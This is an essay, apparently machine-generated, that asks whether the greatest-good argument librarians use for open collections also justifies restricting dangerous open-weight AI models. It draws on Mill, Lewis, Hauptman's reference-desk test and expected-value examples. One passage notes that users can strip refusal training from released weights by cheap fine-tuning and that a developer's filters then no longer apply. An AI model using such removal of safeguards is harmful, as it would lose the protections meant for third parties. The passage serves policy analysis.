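# The greatest-good argument for open information, and whether it also justifies restricting dangerous open-weight AI models

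## Utilitarianism, open libraries and open-weight models

The greatest-good argument for open information is that people should have free access to information because it does society as a whole more good than restriction. Librarians have long used it to defend collections that include offensive, unpopular or risky material. Software companies, researchers and campaigners now make a similar case for open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Because the argument rests on consequences, a critic can ask whether it still supports open access when the consequences are bad, for instance when a downloadable model could help a small group make a biological weapon.

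Whether to restrict open-weight models is a current question in late 2026 because the best of them are only months behind the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged four months between January and May. Companies and governments publicly disagree about restrictions. Anthropic was the most prominent developer that did not sign an industry letter opposing them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Chinese government supports both openness and control, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*.

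### Utilitarianism and expected value

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or rule is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone's welfare. The best-known classical utilitarians are Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) and John Stuart Mill (1806–1873). Mill wrote in *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism*, that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". Later utilitarians disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, or a longer list of goods that includes health and knowledge. But they all add up the gains and losses of everyone affected, count each person equally, and choose the option with the largest total.

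The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* credits Bentham with the phrase "the greatest happiness for the greatest number". The phrase can mislead, because utilitarians don't judge a policy simply by how many people it benefits. A policy that slightly benefits nearly everyone can be worse than one that spares a few people a disaster.

Act utilitarians judge each decision by its own consequences. Rule utilitarians judge general rules by what would happen if society accepted them, and then judge each act by whether it fits the best rules. If a stranger asks a librarian for a manual on explosives, an act utilitarian would weigh this request from this person. A rule utilitarian would consider what happens if librarians in general screen such requests, including the effects on harmless readers who are turned away and others who stop asking. The two views are closer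 in practice, because act utilitarians also keep rules of thumb, though they will break one whenever doing so does more good. Rule utilitarianism does not automatically favour openness, because a rule utilitarian has to compare the rule "publish every model" with alternatives such as "publish every model except those that fail a test for weapons capability".

Nobody deciding whether to publish a model knows what the outcome will be. The usual approach is to calculate the expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that publishing a model would give ten million people a benefit worth one extra day of healthy life each, or about 27,400 years in total. Suppose too that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use it to kill a million people, who would lose 40 years each. That would be a loss of 40 million years, so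 the expected loss is 4,000 years, and the benefit exceeds it by about 23,400. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 40,000 years, which exceeds the benefit by about 12,600.

If *B* is the certain benefit, *L* the possible loss and *p* the probability of that loss, publication has the higher expected value when *B* is greater than *pL*, or when *p* is smaller than *B/L*. With these invented figures, the threshold is 1 in 1,460. Experience would be a poor guide to whether a model's risk is above or below it. Even at 1 in 1,000, which is above the threshold, ten such releases would pass without catastrophe about 99 times in 100, so an observer should expect a clean record whether the policy is good or bad.

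Utilitarians also disagree about whether to judge a decision by its actual or its foreseeable results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in which someone saves a drowning man in 1938 and the man turns out to be Adolf Hitler. The rescue was wrong if judged by its actual results, but right if judged by what the rescuer could have known. Foreseeable results are the more useful standard for release decisions, since a developer has to choose before knowing what will happen. By that standard, a developer who publishes a reckless model acts wrongly even if, by luck, it causes no harm.

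### Intellectual freedom in libraries

Librarians use the term "intellectual freedom" for the freedom to seek, receive and share information and ideas. The American Library Association's *Intellectual Freedom and Censorship Q & A* describes it as every person's right to information from all points of view, in all formats and without restriction. It applies to what librarians collect and to what they provide on request.

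The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions, or IFLA (1999), calls on libraries to "acquire, preserve and make available the widest variety of materials". No library can buy everything, so librarians distinguish selection, which follows a written collection policy, from censorship, which departs from that policy out of personal belief or fear of controversy. A library can also censor a book without removing it. The American Library Association's examples include keeping an ordinary lending book behind a desk, so that readers have to ask for it. By that standard, a closed AI model looks rather like a book behind the desk, since users get what it contains only by asking, and the provider may refuse.

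The code of ethics in the American Library Association's *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies (Old Number 40)* commits librarians to "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested this kind of commitment in 1976. According to *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach* (2003), he visited six public and seven academic libraries, tried to look like a person of questionable character, and asked for material on building a bomb that could blow up a house. Holt (2003), in *PATRIOT Games and Patriot Acts*, recounts that the librarians gave him relatively unquestioning, though sometimes ineffective, help. Hauptman concluded that a librarian's responsibility for the community's safety outweighs the commitment to an individual's right to seek information.

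A language model acts as both a library collection and a reference service. Its training gives it much of what a large collection holds, and unlike a book, it can answer a particular person's questions and follow-up questions. A defence of open shelves therefore covers only part of what a model does, and someone defending open-weight models also needs an argument about open reference service.

IFLA calls access to expressions of knowledge a fundamental right. This rights-based defence does not depend on the consequences of access; philosophers call such defences deontological. Someone who relies on it alone can defend a release while accepting that it would do more harm than good, which a utilitarian cannot do. The rights-based defence still leaves other questions to settle, such as whether the right extends to model weights at all and whether the safety of others can ever override it.

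### Open-weight and closed models

The weights of a model, also called its parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them by training the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model on suitable computers without paying to train it.

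An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the term overstates what most developers share, because they usually keep back the training data or the full code. Outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or an interface that lets their own software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model by training it further on chosen examples, but the customers never hold the weights and the developer can withdraw access.

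Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or that detect and block misuse. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse. Others, such as filters on inputs and outputs, run outside the model. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives the example of Anthropic, which screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts.

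Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer's filters, monitoring and account closures don't apply to anyone who runs the model on a private machine. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing this as minimal, and add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

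The developer also cannot take the weights back. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which hinders casual users, but that anyone who has already copied the files can keep them or post them elsewhere. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix it for every user at once. Licences offer limited help. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

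Supporters of open release do not deny this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter against restriction, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Printed books share some of this permanence, since a library can withdraw its own copy but not privately owned copies. Unlike a book, however, a released model can have its safety features removed.

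### Capability, uplift and marginal risk

A dangerous capability is one that could help people cause large-scale harm, chiefly through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Whether a model with such a capability makes the world more dangerous depends on who uses it and what they could already do without it.

Uplift is how much a tool improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with what that person had already. It varies between users, so a model that can explain a laboratory method may help a beginner a great deal and a virologist not at all. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This finding concerns uplift to novices, and failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than showing that it exists.

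Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already cause with substitutes, such as a rival model, a textbook, or the stolen weights of a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. If a good substitute exists, a new release adds little risk, but it also adds less benefit, because people could have used the substitute instead. Anyone who weighs harms against benefits therefore has to subtract what was already available from both.

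Bengio and colleagues warn that small marginal risks can also add up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10% over the previous level, the final risk is about 2.6 times the original, although no single increase looked alarming. A developer who compares each new model only with the latest one available will miss the cumulative increase.

### The question

If the reason for open access is that it increases welfare, that reason doesn't apply where access lowers welfare. This follows for books as well as AI models. People dispute whether access to an AI model ever lowers welfare, and who is entitled to judge whether it does.

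Much of the public argument about models is already about their consequences. The companies behind the Microsoft letter argue that defenders against cyberattack need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the opposite seems at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years. But he also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, says he has never sought to ban the category, and wants models tested before release to determine how risky they are. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories build on open ones or sell the computing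 that runs them.

The question of who may judge is harder to settle by testing. A developer, a regulator or a court with the power to withhold a model will sometimes withhold a useful one, and may do so for bad reasons. A utilitarian has to count those errors and abuses along with the harms that the power prevents. A utilitarian can therefore consistently believe that some releases would lower welfare and still oppose giving anyone the authority to stop them, if that authority would do more damage than the releases.

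The greatest-good principle can support restriction when the facts differ, and anyone who changes their conclusion can change it back when better evidence arrives. But nobody can withdraw a model's weights after publication. A developer who withholds a model today can still publish it next month, though the month's benefits would be lost, while a developer who publishes it and then has second thoughts can only stop handing out further copies.

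## The utilitarian case for open library collections

Most of the arguments librarians use to defend open collections by their consequences come from the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), on freedom of thought and discussion. The American library profession adopted these arguments only in the 1930s. For decades before that, its leaders had believed that the best way to serve the public was to keep bad books away from it.

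### Mill on suppressed opinions

Mill argues that neither the law nor public pressure should silence an opinion, even if only one person holds it. Early in *On Liberty*, he says he will not rely on any "abstract right" that is independent of utility. David Lewis (1989) accordingly treats Mill's case as resting on utility alone, while C. L. Ten (1980) finds non-utilitarian elements in it. On either reading, the second chapter is mostly about what everyone loses when an opinion is silenced.

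The suppressed opinion may be true, in which case people lose the chance to correct a mistake. Mill says that a censor who rules this out is claiming to be infallible. One of his examples is Marcus Aurelius, a Roman emperor whom he greatly admired but who persecuted the Christians. Mill agrees that governments must act on fallible beliefs, since they would never do anything if they waited for certainty. But he thinks people are entitled to rely on a belief only because others have been free to attack it and have failed, so a government that bans such attacks removes its own grounds for confidence.

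Mill thinks that more often each side has part of the truth, so suppressing the minority's view deprives the majority of the part it is missing.

Even a completely false opinion is useful, because people who never have to answer objections forget the reasons for their own beliefs. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," Mill writes. Eventually people also forget what their beliefs mean, and recite them as dogma without letting them affect how they live.

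Censors often object that an opinion is dangerous, whether or not it is true. Mill answers that the usefulness of an opinion is also a matter of opinion, and just as open to dispute. Someone who bans a view as harmful therefore has to be as certain of the harm as other censors are of the falsehood. This is the part of the chapter most relevant to restricting dangerous information, because people who want to restrict it rarely claim that it is false.

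Mill thought persecution could defeat the truth. He called the idea that truth always wins in the end one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces, and pointed out that persecutors had put down the Reformation many times before Luther. If he was right, censorship does more harm, because a useful idea may vanish for generations.

Mill also accepted limits on free expression. In the third chapter he says that a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Jonathan Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, concludes that Mill's principle never permits an outright ban on expression that people can consume without direct and immediate harm to others, but does permit censorship of a few extraordinary kinds of expression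 that necessarily harm others.

Mill's argument is almost entirely about opinions. Libraries also hold chemistry textbooks, medical references and repair manuals, which readers do not usually consult to test their beliefs in debate. A librarian defending access to these works has to rely less on Mill's account of how people find the truth and more on the practical value of the knowledge and Mill's distrust of anyone who claims to know which works will do harm.

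### From the best reading to every point of view

The motto of the American Library Association is "The best reading, for the largest number, at the least cost." It resembles Bentham's principle of the greatest happiness for the greatest number, but adds the aim of minimizing cost. The association's *Mission & Priorities* says that it adopted the motto in 1892 and that its Council reinstated it in 1988. Some members would prefer to drop it. In the blog post *judy jetson among the flintstones* (2004), an exasperated librarian reported that the Council had just voted down a resolution to rescind it.

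In 1892 the important word was "best". Ronald Heckart's *The Library as a Marketplace of Ideas* describes the librarians of that period as stewards who collected what respectable opinion considered sound and useful. Justin Winsor, writing in 1876, wanted libraries to stock the books that people asked for, "the exclusion of vicious books being assured", and then to coax readers towards better ones. Emily Knox's *Supporting Intellectual Freedom* (2014) connects this policy with a belief that reading directly affects conduct, so that good books produce good behaviour and bad books produce bad behaviour. A utilitarian who shared that belief would have had a reason to keep some books off the shelves.

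Librarians moved away from stewardship for several reasons, and Heckart does not think anyone can say how much each contributed. One reason was that it had not worked, because adults kept reading what they liked. After 23 years in library work, Melvil Dewey advised his colleagues to run an efficient business and "let people get their own meat and poison". The Depression and the radical movements of the 1930s then made unconventional ideas harder to dismiss. In the late 1930s some libraries removed John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, and the outrage led the American Library Association to adopt its first Library Bill of Rights in 1939. According to Knox, the association adapted it from a statement that the Des Moines Public Library had issued a year earlier. In the Bill, the association called on libraries to represent all sides of disputed questions, as far as the available material allowed.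 Stewardship lasted longest in the children's room, and the association did not formally oppose restrictions on minors until 1972.

Knox describes the new attitude as agnostic, meaning that librarians came to believe nobody can know how a particular text will affect a particular reader. They still wanted to benefit the public, as the stewards had, but they no longer thought they could predict which books would do so. A librarian who holds this view can still believe that some texts do a great deal of damage, but not that librarians can reliably identify them.

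### The marketplace of ideas

Heckart traces the ethic that replaced stewardship to the concept of a marketplace of ideas, which he attributes mainly to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of five Russian emigrants who had distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Holmes dissented, arguing that people reach the "ultimate good" through free trade in ideas, and that the best test of an idea's truth is whether it can win acceptance in competition with others.

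Heckart calls this a process theory because it relies on competition between ideas, not on any official, to sort the good from the bad. A library that stocks all points of view puts the theory into practice, and its librarian does not need to know which view is right.

For a utilitarian, the marketplace of ideas is useful only if it leads to better beliefs and better lives, and Heckart gives several reasons to doubt that it does. An unregulated market favours the ideas of people with money and power, so librarians who want a fair one have to seek out neglected material. The profession has never settled how far they should go. Readers also choose ideas for both emotional and rational reasons, and a vicious idea may sometimes win. Holmes accepted this, and wrote in a later case that if citizens came to favour a proletarian dictatorship, free speech meant letting them establish one.

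Librarians have found that hard to accept in particular cases. In 1984 the California Library Association gave exhibition space to a publisher of books that denied the Holocaust, then took it back. John Swan and Noel Peattie later debated the decision at a conference and in a book. Swan would have let the publisher exhibit because he trusted truth to prevail given enough time, while Peattie would have refused because he thought intellectual freedom was connected to other values that could outweigh it. A utilitarian could agree with either of them, depending on how the exhibition would affect the people who saw it and those it defamed.

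Holmes himself made an exception for danger. He would have let the government suppress opinions that threatened such imminent interference with lawful and pressing purposes that "an immediate check is required to save the country". The exception depends on how soon the harm would come as well as how bad it would be. Holmes does not explain why in this passage, but the reason is presumably that the competition of ideas needs time. Opponents may well succeed in answering a pamphlet if they have a year, but not if it will start a riot in ten minutes.

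Heckart prefers a different justification. He argues that access to ideas, true or false, helps people develop and direct their own lives, and he connects this access with human dignity. A utilitarian can count personal growth as a benefit but has to weigh it against the harm that access does to others. Someone who thinks dignity requires access may refuse to weigh it against that harm.

### Doyle's case against censorship

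Martin Frické, Kay Mathiesen and Don Fallis argued in 2000 that support for intellectual freedom should rest on a social contract, and that what people can get from a library should depend on the good of society. According to Knox, they concluded that libraries should leave out some information because merely giving access to it would violate rights or have bad consequences.

Tony Doyle reached the opposite conclusion the following year in "A Utilitarian Case for Intellectual Freedom in Libraries", published in the *Library Quarterly*. He drew on Mill and reasoned, according to Knox, that nobody can tell in advance "precisely which set of ideas or images" would cause net harm once in print. Macdonald's *Intellectual Freedom and Social Responsibility in Library and Information Science* (2023) quotes Doyle describing the article as "a case against all forms of censorship".

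Citing Doyle, Macdonald explains that a defence based on consequences can take the form of rule utilitarianism, with intellectual freedom as a de facto right, so it does not require a fresh calculation for every book. Librarians would treat access as a right in their daily work and would not reconsider it whenever someone complained. The only justification for this practice would be that it has the best results.

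If nobody can tell in advance which publications will do net harm and which will do net good, that uncertainty alone does not favour openness. Doyle's reason supports a general rule of access only if publications do more good than harm on average and censors are bad at picking out the exceptions. The word "precisely" also sets a high standard. A librarian who cannot rank a thousand novels by their effect on welfare may still be able to recognise one unusually dangerous document.

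David McMenemy (2014), in *Advocating a Utilitarian profession in a Kantian world*, thinks that librarianship has a utilitarian basis. Public libraries in Britain expanded when politicians justified public services by their benefit to the majority, and librarians still argue this way. McMenemy acknowledges that a minority bears some of the cost. In 2013 the children's author Terry Deary complained that free lending deprives writers, publishers and booksellers of income. Britain pays authors a small sum when libraries lend their books, but publishers receive only what the library paid for its copies. A utilitarian has to count these losses, but can still support libraries if readers gain more than writers and publishers lose.

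McMenemy advises librarians to stop arguing from the general benefit and instead claim that citizens have a right to a library service. His reason is mainly tactical. He believes that the politicians who fund libraries now think in terms of individual rights and are not persuaded by claims about benefits to society. The utilitarian argument could fail to persuade them and still be sound.

### The argument in six premises

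Together, these writers provide the materials for the following argument.

1. The right policy is the one with the best overall consequences for everyone's welfare.
2. Most people who look for information have harmless purposes.
3. Knowledge has wide benefits, including for people who never use the library.
4. Any one item adds little harm, either because the harm it could do is small or because readers could get the same information elsewhere.
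5. People with the power to restrict access make mistakes and abuse the power.
6. A firm rule of open access does more good than judging each item or each reader separately.

The conclusion is that libraries should adopt a firm rule of open access. Only the opening statement about consequences is a moral principle. The other five are factual claims, and each could be true of novels but false of something else.

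The librarian Dorothy Broderick defended the belief that most readers are harmless. Charles Bunge, in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian*, quotes her as saying in 1982 that most people with access to all points of view will choose whatever is least destructive to themselves and society. She worried "far more about decisions based on ignorance". Her claim expresses confidence rather than a measurement, and it would be difficult to test because librarians deliberately avoid collecting the evidence. Bunge recommends limiting what a library records about its users, who may see the records and how long it keeps them. Still, most people who borrow books on poisons are almost certainly not poisoners.

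The benefits are easier to illustrate than to add up. Heckart reproduces Kenneth Dowlin's list of the kinds of information everyone should be able to get, including information about elections, health, safety, jobs and the necessities of life. Some of this information helps people other than the reader. A parent who learns to recognise a child's illness helps the child, and voters who know what their government is doing may improve it for everyone.

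There is good evidence that censors abuse their power, giving reasons that sound respectable while acting on others. Heckart says the libraries that removed *The Grapes of Wrath* gave moral reasons, but the main objection was to its politics. Knox describes how local people in Bartlesville, Oklahoma, accused the librarian Ruth Brown in the 1950s of stocking communist propaganda. Somebody had planted the pamphlets, and her accusers' real complaint was that she worked for racial equality.

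Librarians restrict more than their principles allow. Marjorie Fiske interviewed California librarians for a 1959 report and found that they tended to choose books that would not cause controversy. In a 2008 survey of 655 school librarians, which Knox also cites, 70% said they avoided buying titles that were likely to draw complaints. The chance of a complaint is a poor guide to the chance of harm. A firm written policy can help, because a librarian can resist an angry parent more easily by pointing to it than by defending a personal judgement.

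This evidence comes from disputes over politics, morals and taste. It supports strong suspicion of anyone who wants to remove a novel. It is weaker evidence about how often experts would make mistakes if they only had to identify instructions for mass killing, because that question is narrower and they could test some of their answers.

An invented example shows how the factual claims combine to support a firm rule. Suppose that 100,000 people ask a library system for sensitive material and that ten of them intend harm. Librarians screen the requests and refuse eight of the ten, but they also refuse 5% of the harmless readers, or about 5,000 people. They turn away roughly 625 harmless readers for each dangerous one. If nine out of ten of the dangerous readers they refuse get the material from a bookshop instead, they turn away about 6,250 harmless readers for each dangerous one they stop.

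Screening is then worthwhile only if stopping one such reader prevents more harm than 6,250 refusals cause. It clearly is if the reader would have killed thousands of people, even though 99.99% of those who asked were harmless, but clearly isn't if the reader would have broken a window. The case for a firm rule therefore depends heavily on the claim that any one item adds little harm. Where that claim is true, librarians have good reason to keep the shelves open even if they are quite wrong about how honest their readers are or how competent censors are.

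### Tests of what librarians do

Researchers have tested whether librarians answer dangerous-sounding questions. In the best-known test, in 1976, Robert Hauptman put a bomb question to librarians at 13 libraries. According to *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach*, he first made sure each time that he was talking to the reference librarian. Holt recounts that the librarians mostly helped him without question, though their help was sometimes ineffective. Robert Dowd later ran a similar test with a question about an illegal drug, which he published in 1990 as a test of reference performance. Both men posed as ordinary library users so that the librarians would behave normally, which researchers call an unobtrusive method.

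Hauptman's result has at least two explanations. The librarians may have believed in open access so firmly that they helped a man who looked suspicious, or they may not have thought about it much. Bunge cites Samuel Rothstein's description of reference work, in which librarians must answer strangers instantly on almost any subject, in public and under time pressure. Rothstein adds that they are often less than diligent. A hurried routine would explain help that was both unquestioning and ineffective at least as well as a principle would. Thirteen visits by one person are not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

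These tests measured how librarians behaved, not whether their answers helped or harmed anyone. Hauptman did not intend to blow up a house, so the librarians who helped him caused no explosion, and refusing him would not have prevented one. To find out whether open reference service does more good than harm, a researcher would have to compare what happens to real readers and the people around them when librarians answer such questions and when they refuse. Serious harm would be so rare that even a large study might not record any cases.

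Hauptman's conclusion that the safety of the community comes first started a discussion, but the profession did not adopt it. In *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information*, introducing a journal issue on library ethics, Hauptman (1991) recalls that virtually nothing was in print on the subject before his experiment, and that a flood of articles, books and conferences followed in the 1980s. The American Library Association's 1981 code of ethics required librarians to resist all efforts to censor library materials. In a 2002 book quoted by Knox, Hauptman himself observed that library schools teach students to defend intellectual freedom and that graduates generally continue to do so.

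Many librarians objected to taking on a duty to protect people. Broderick said that librarians who make such value judgements put themselves in the same category as censors, since both assume that if people can misuse information, they will. Bunge objected that reference librarians know how to find information but have no special knowledge of a reader's values or of how the reader ought to use it. Rosemary Ruhig Du Mont, writing in the same issue as Hauptman, added that librarians who believed in a wider responsibility to society had never produced a clear and generally accepted moral principle to support it.

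Broderick's reply is strongest when the person at risk is the reader, who can reasonably claim the right to run that risk, but Hauptman was worried about the neighbours. Bunge allows for danger to other people when he discusses the related question of whether librarians may ever disclose what a reader has been looking for. He would permit disclosure if the law requires it, or if the librarian has thought very carefully and is highly certain that keeping the secret will have serious consequences.

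## Whether the same argument supports restriction

Bunge's exception for serious danger and the general case for open libraries both rest on consequences. Diana Woodward (1990), in a special issue of *Library Trends* on intellectual freedom, argued that a librarian who defends open libraries this way has to show that people are better off when they can read everything that anyone writes. Some works probably make people worse off, so the librarian starts to sort works into the good and the harmful, and tends to end up defending only the good ones. Woodward thought that this "is not defending intellectual freedom in principle".

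Woodward set out two rights-based arguments as alternatives. The first is that if people are essentially rational, and need other people's ideas to reason, then limiting their access to ideas attacks what makes them human. The second uses a test from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could consistently want everyone to follow. Nobody could consistently want the truth withheld from everyone, because then nobody would know which truths to withhold. Woodward admitted that she could find no such inconsistency in the rule "withhold harmful information", but anyone who follows it has to work out which information does harm, and is soon arguing about consequences again. The rule "withhold no information" is also consistent, and under it no reader has to justify a request.

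Woodward called the rights-based defence "safer", meaning only that it allows fewer exceptions. She did not claim that it was more valid, and she accepted that consequences might justify some limits. A defence with fewer exceptions appeals to someone who is already sure of the conclusion and wants to protect it from facts that count against it, but it is less useful to a developer who does not yet know whether publishing a particular model would be right.

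A utilitarian can agree that a few publications lower welfare and still reject a particular restriction, for instance because attackers would get the same help elsewhere.

### Lewis's Inquisitor

In *Mill and milquetoast*, the philosopher David Lewis (1989) tests Mill's argument on an imaginary opponent who accepts nearly all of it. He first observes that Mill argues without taking sides. Mill offers believers and atheists a single list of the benefits of toleration, which either could accept, instead of telling believers that there is no God and that atheism is therefore harmless. Lewis adds to the list the insult people feel when someone else decides what they may read, the danger that a tyrant will take over the informers and files that suppression requires, and the chance that later thinkers will turn today's errors into truths.

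Lewis then imagines an Inquisitor who is a sincere utilitarian. The Inquisitor grants every item on Mill's list and admits that he may be wrong. But he believes that heresy leads to eternal damnation, that it is contagious, and that far fewer people will encounter it if he is ruthless. He does not expect to save the heretics, since God would see through a forced conversion, and hopes only to protect people who have not yet met their teachings. Although he hates cruelty, he suppresses the heresy because the harm he fears outweighs everything on the list, even after he allows for his own doubts.

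Mill requires an opinion to survive free discussion before anyone relies on it. This requirement does not stop the Inquisitor from burning heretics, because he can meet it by debating them for a while first.

In an expected-value calculation, publication is better when the probability of catastrophe is below *B/L*, the benefit divided by the possible loss. The Inquisitor's reasoning is an extreme case, because damnation makes the loss infinite and any probability above zero then justifies suppression. A finite catastrophe can have nearly the same effect. If publishing a model would bring 27,400 years of healthy life, as in the earlier example, but might kill eight billion people who would each lose 40 years, the threshold is about 1 in 12 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the decision would depend on a guess.

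Nick Bostrom (2011) accepts reasoning of this form in *Information Hazards*. He argues that risks of human extinction can deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely and remote, and adds that the main technological risks are not clearly unlikely or remote. The same reasoning can also support open release. Someone who believes that a few companies or governments with closed AI would establish a permanent tyranny can treat almost any risk from open release as worth taking.

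Woodward also criticizes a sincere Inquisitor for the information he relied on, not for his motive. Her criticism suggests judging fears about a dangerous model by the evidence for them. Researchers can at least partly test whether a model helps beginners grow a virus, whereas the Inquisitor could not test his beliefs about damnation. His example is therefore a weak objection to restricting models on good evidence, but a strong one to restricting them because someone has described a terrible enough outcome.

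### A treaty of toleration

Lewis thinks utilitarians can defend toleration better by dropping the neutral list. Suppose the heretics are as sure of themselves as the Inquisitor and would suppress orthodoxy if they could. If one side could win easily, it would suppress the other, and Lewis has no utilitarian argument that would persuade it not to. If they are about equally strong, each has to weigh toleration against a war it might lose.

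Let *V*, *T* and *D* be the values that one side puts on victory, toleration and defeat, and let *q* be its chance of winning. It prefers toleration to war when *T* is greater than *qV* + (1 − *q*)*D*. If victory is worth 100, toleration 60 and defeat 0, war at even odds is worth 50, so toleration is better. If the side has a 70% chance of winning, war is worth 70 and it attacks. At even odds, the side prefers toleration when it would lose more by going from toleration to defeat than it would gain by going from toleration to victory.

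When both sides meet the condition, mutual toleration is stable, because a side that resumed persecution would bring persecution on itself. Lewis calls this a treaty of toleration, although the parties may never write it down. Strict utilitarians could not rely on each other's honour, because each would break its word for a large enough gain in welfare. The treaty therefore also requires that neither side can prepare a surprise attack in secret. The Inquisitor keeps the treaty to protect orthodoxy, and the heretics keep it to protect heresy.

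These conditions fit a conflict between creeds much better than they fit a weapon. Heretics can offer the orthodox the same toleration they receive, but someone who wants help making a virus has nothing comparable to offer. Until he has the weapon, he is also far weaker than the state, so there is no parity of power when a developer has to decide whether to publish. He can run a downloaded model on a private computer, which lets him prepare in the kind of secrecy that would undermine Lewis's treaty. And if he expects to remain anonymous, or is willing to die, he may not fear defeat.

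Two well-armed governments come closer to meeting the conditions, since each may fear defeat more than it hopes for victory. That fear gives them a reason not to attack each other, but no reason to let everyone else have the weapons.

The treaty is more relevant to other uses of models, such as writing, arguing and looking things up. Political parties, companies and countries all have reason to fear that their rivals will decide which models the public may have. A party that might lose the next election could prefer a general rule of open release to a licensing office that its opponents will one day run. This is a good utilitarian reason to protect models that spread unwelcome opinions, but a poor reason to protect help with weapons, which no party needs to keep its opinions in circulation.

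### Rules with exceptions

Lewis would be cautious about drawing that line. His simple treaty would exclude factions that are too weak to retaliate, too intolerant to tolerate others in return, or too dangerous to be worth the bargain. Many philosophers have wanted to exclude some of these factions. Godfrey-Smith (2026) recalls Karl Popper's warning that intolerant people may destroy a society that tolerates them, and John Rawls's view that society may restrain them when they endanger it. But Lewis prefers one loose rule of toleration for everybody, because factions constantly grow, split and merge, and with many exceptions nobody could tell a breach of the treaty from permitted suppression.

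Lewis accepts the few exceptions that already exist, such as those for defamation and for falsely shouting "fire" in a theatre. They restrict how people express themselves, and nobody needs to shout "fire" to express an opinion. Even so, some people try to stretch these exceptions, for instance by claiming that denouncing conscription is as dangerous as shouting "fire". In his view, experience has shown that the existing exceptions are safe enough, but trying new ones would be foolhardy.

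An exception for models that could help someone make a biological weapon would do little to limit the expression of opinion, because nobody needs such a model to express one. But officials who could withhold dangerous models might later call a model dangerous just because it is good at political persuasion.

Jacobson (2021), in *A Defense of Mill's Argument for the "Practical Inseparability" of the Liberties*, argues that once the law allows people in power to silence one category of opinion, they have an incentive to push other opinions they despise into it. Jacobson reads Mill as a rule utilitarian for whom the best rules include a right to express any opinion, even when silencing someone would improve welfare in a particular case. Part of the reason is that people are poor judges of unwelcome opinions, because they adopt their friends' views, notice evidence that confirms what they already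 think, and avoid hearing the best arguments against it. *Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear* likewise treats Mill's pessimism about human nature as a reason to tolerate much false and even hateful speech.

Censors may be selfish as well as biased. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people with access to secrets overrate the danger of publishing them because the secrets are the source of their power. Kantrowitz argued that in peacetime, openness works better than secrecy even for building military strength.

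Restriction can also create dangers. The provider of a closed model may record what its users ask, and a later government could demand the records. Bostrom imagines how useful a modern Stalin would find everyone's emails and search queries, including those written before he came to power. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record of their questions with the developer. A utilitarian has to count this risk against keeping models closed, even when the models are dangerous.

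Bostrom suggests that the strongest reason for a policy without exceptions may be that people who allow themselves convenient exceptions to truth-seeking may destroy a valuable and fragile norm, a danger he calls a norm hazard. He does not decide whether this danger outweighs the danger of the knowledge itself.

An invented example shows how the choice between the two rules can depend on how many harmless models the exception blocks. Suppose that developers finish 1,000 models and that publishing each would add 27,400 years of healthy life. One of the models also has a 10% chance of enabling an attack that would destroy 40 million years of healthy life, an expected loss of 4 million. A test that catches this model 80% of the time prevents an expected loss of 3.2 million years. If the test also blocks 2% of the harmless models, people lose about 550,000 years, so the exception does much more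 good than harm. But if officials gradually widen the exception until it blocks 12% of the harmless models, that loss rises to about 3.3 million years, and a rule with no exceptions would have been better.

The number of decisions someone has to make also affects whether they need general rules. Woodward explains that rule utilitarians work out their rules at leisure so that they can apply them quickly, and accept that the rules will sometimes give the wrong answer. Librarians who answer strangers' questions all day need such rules, but a developer that publishes a few models a year, after months of work on each, has time to examine them one by one.

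### When rights conflict

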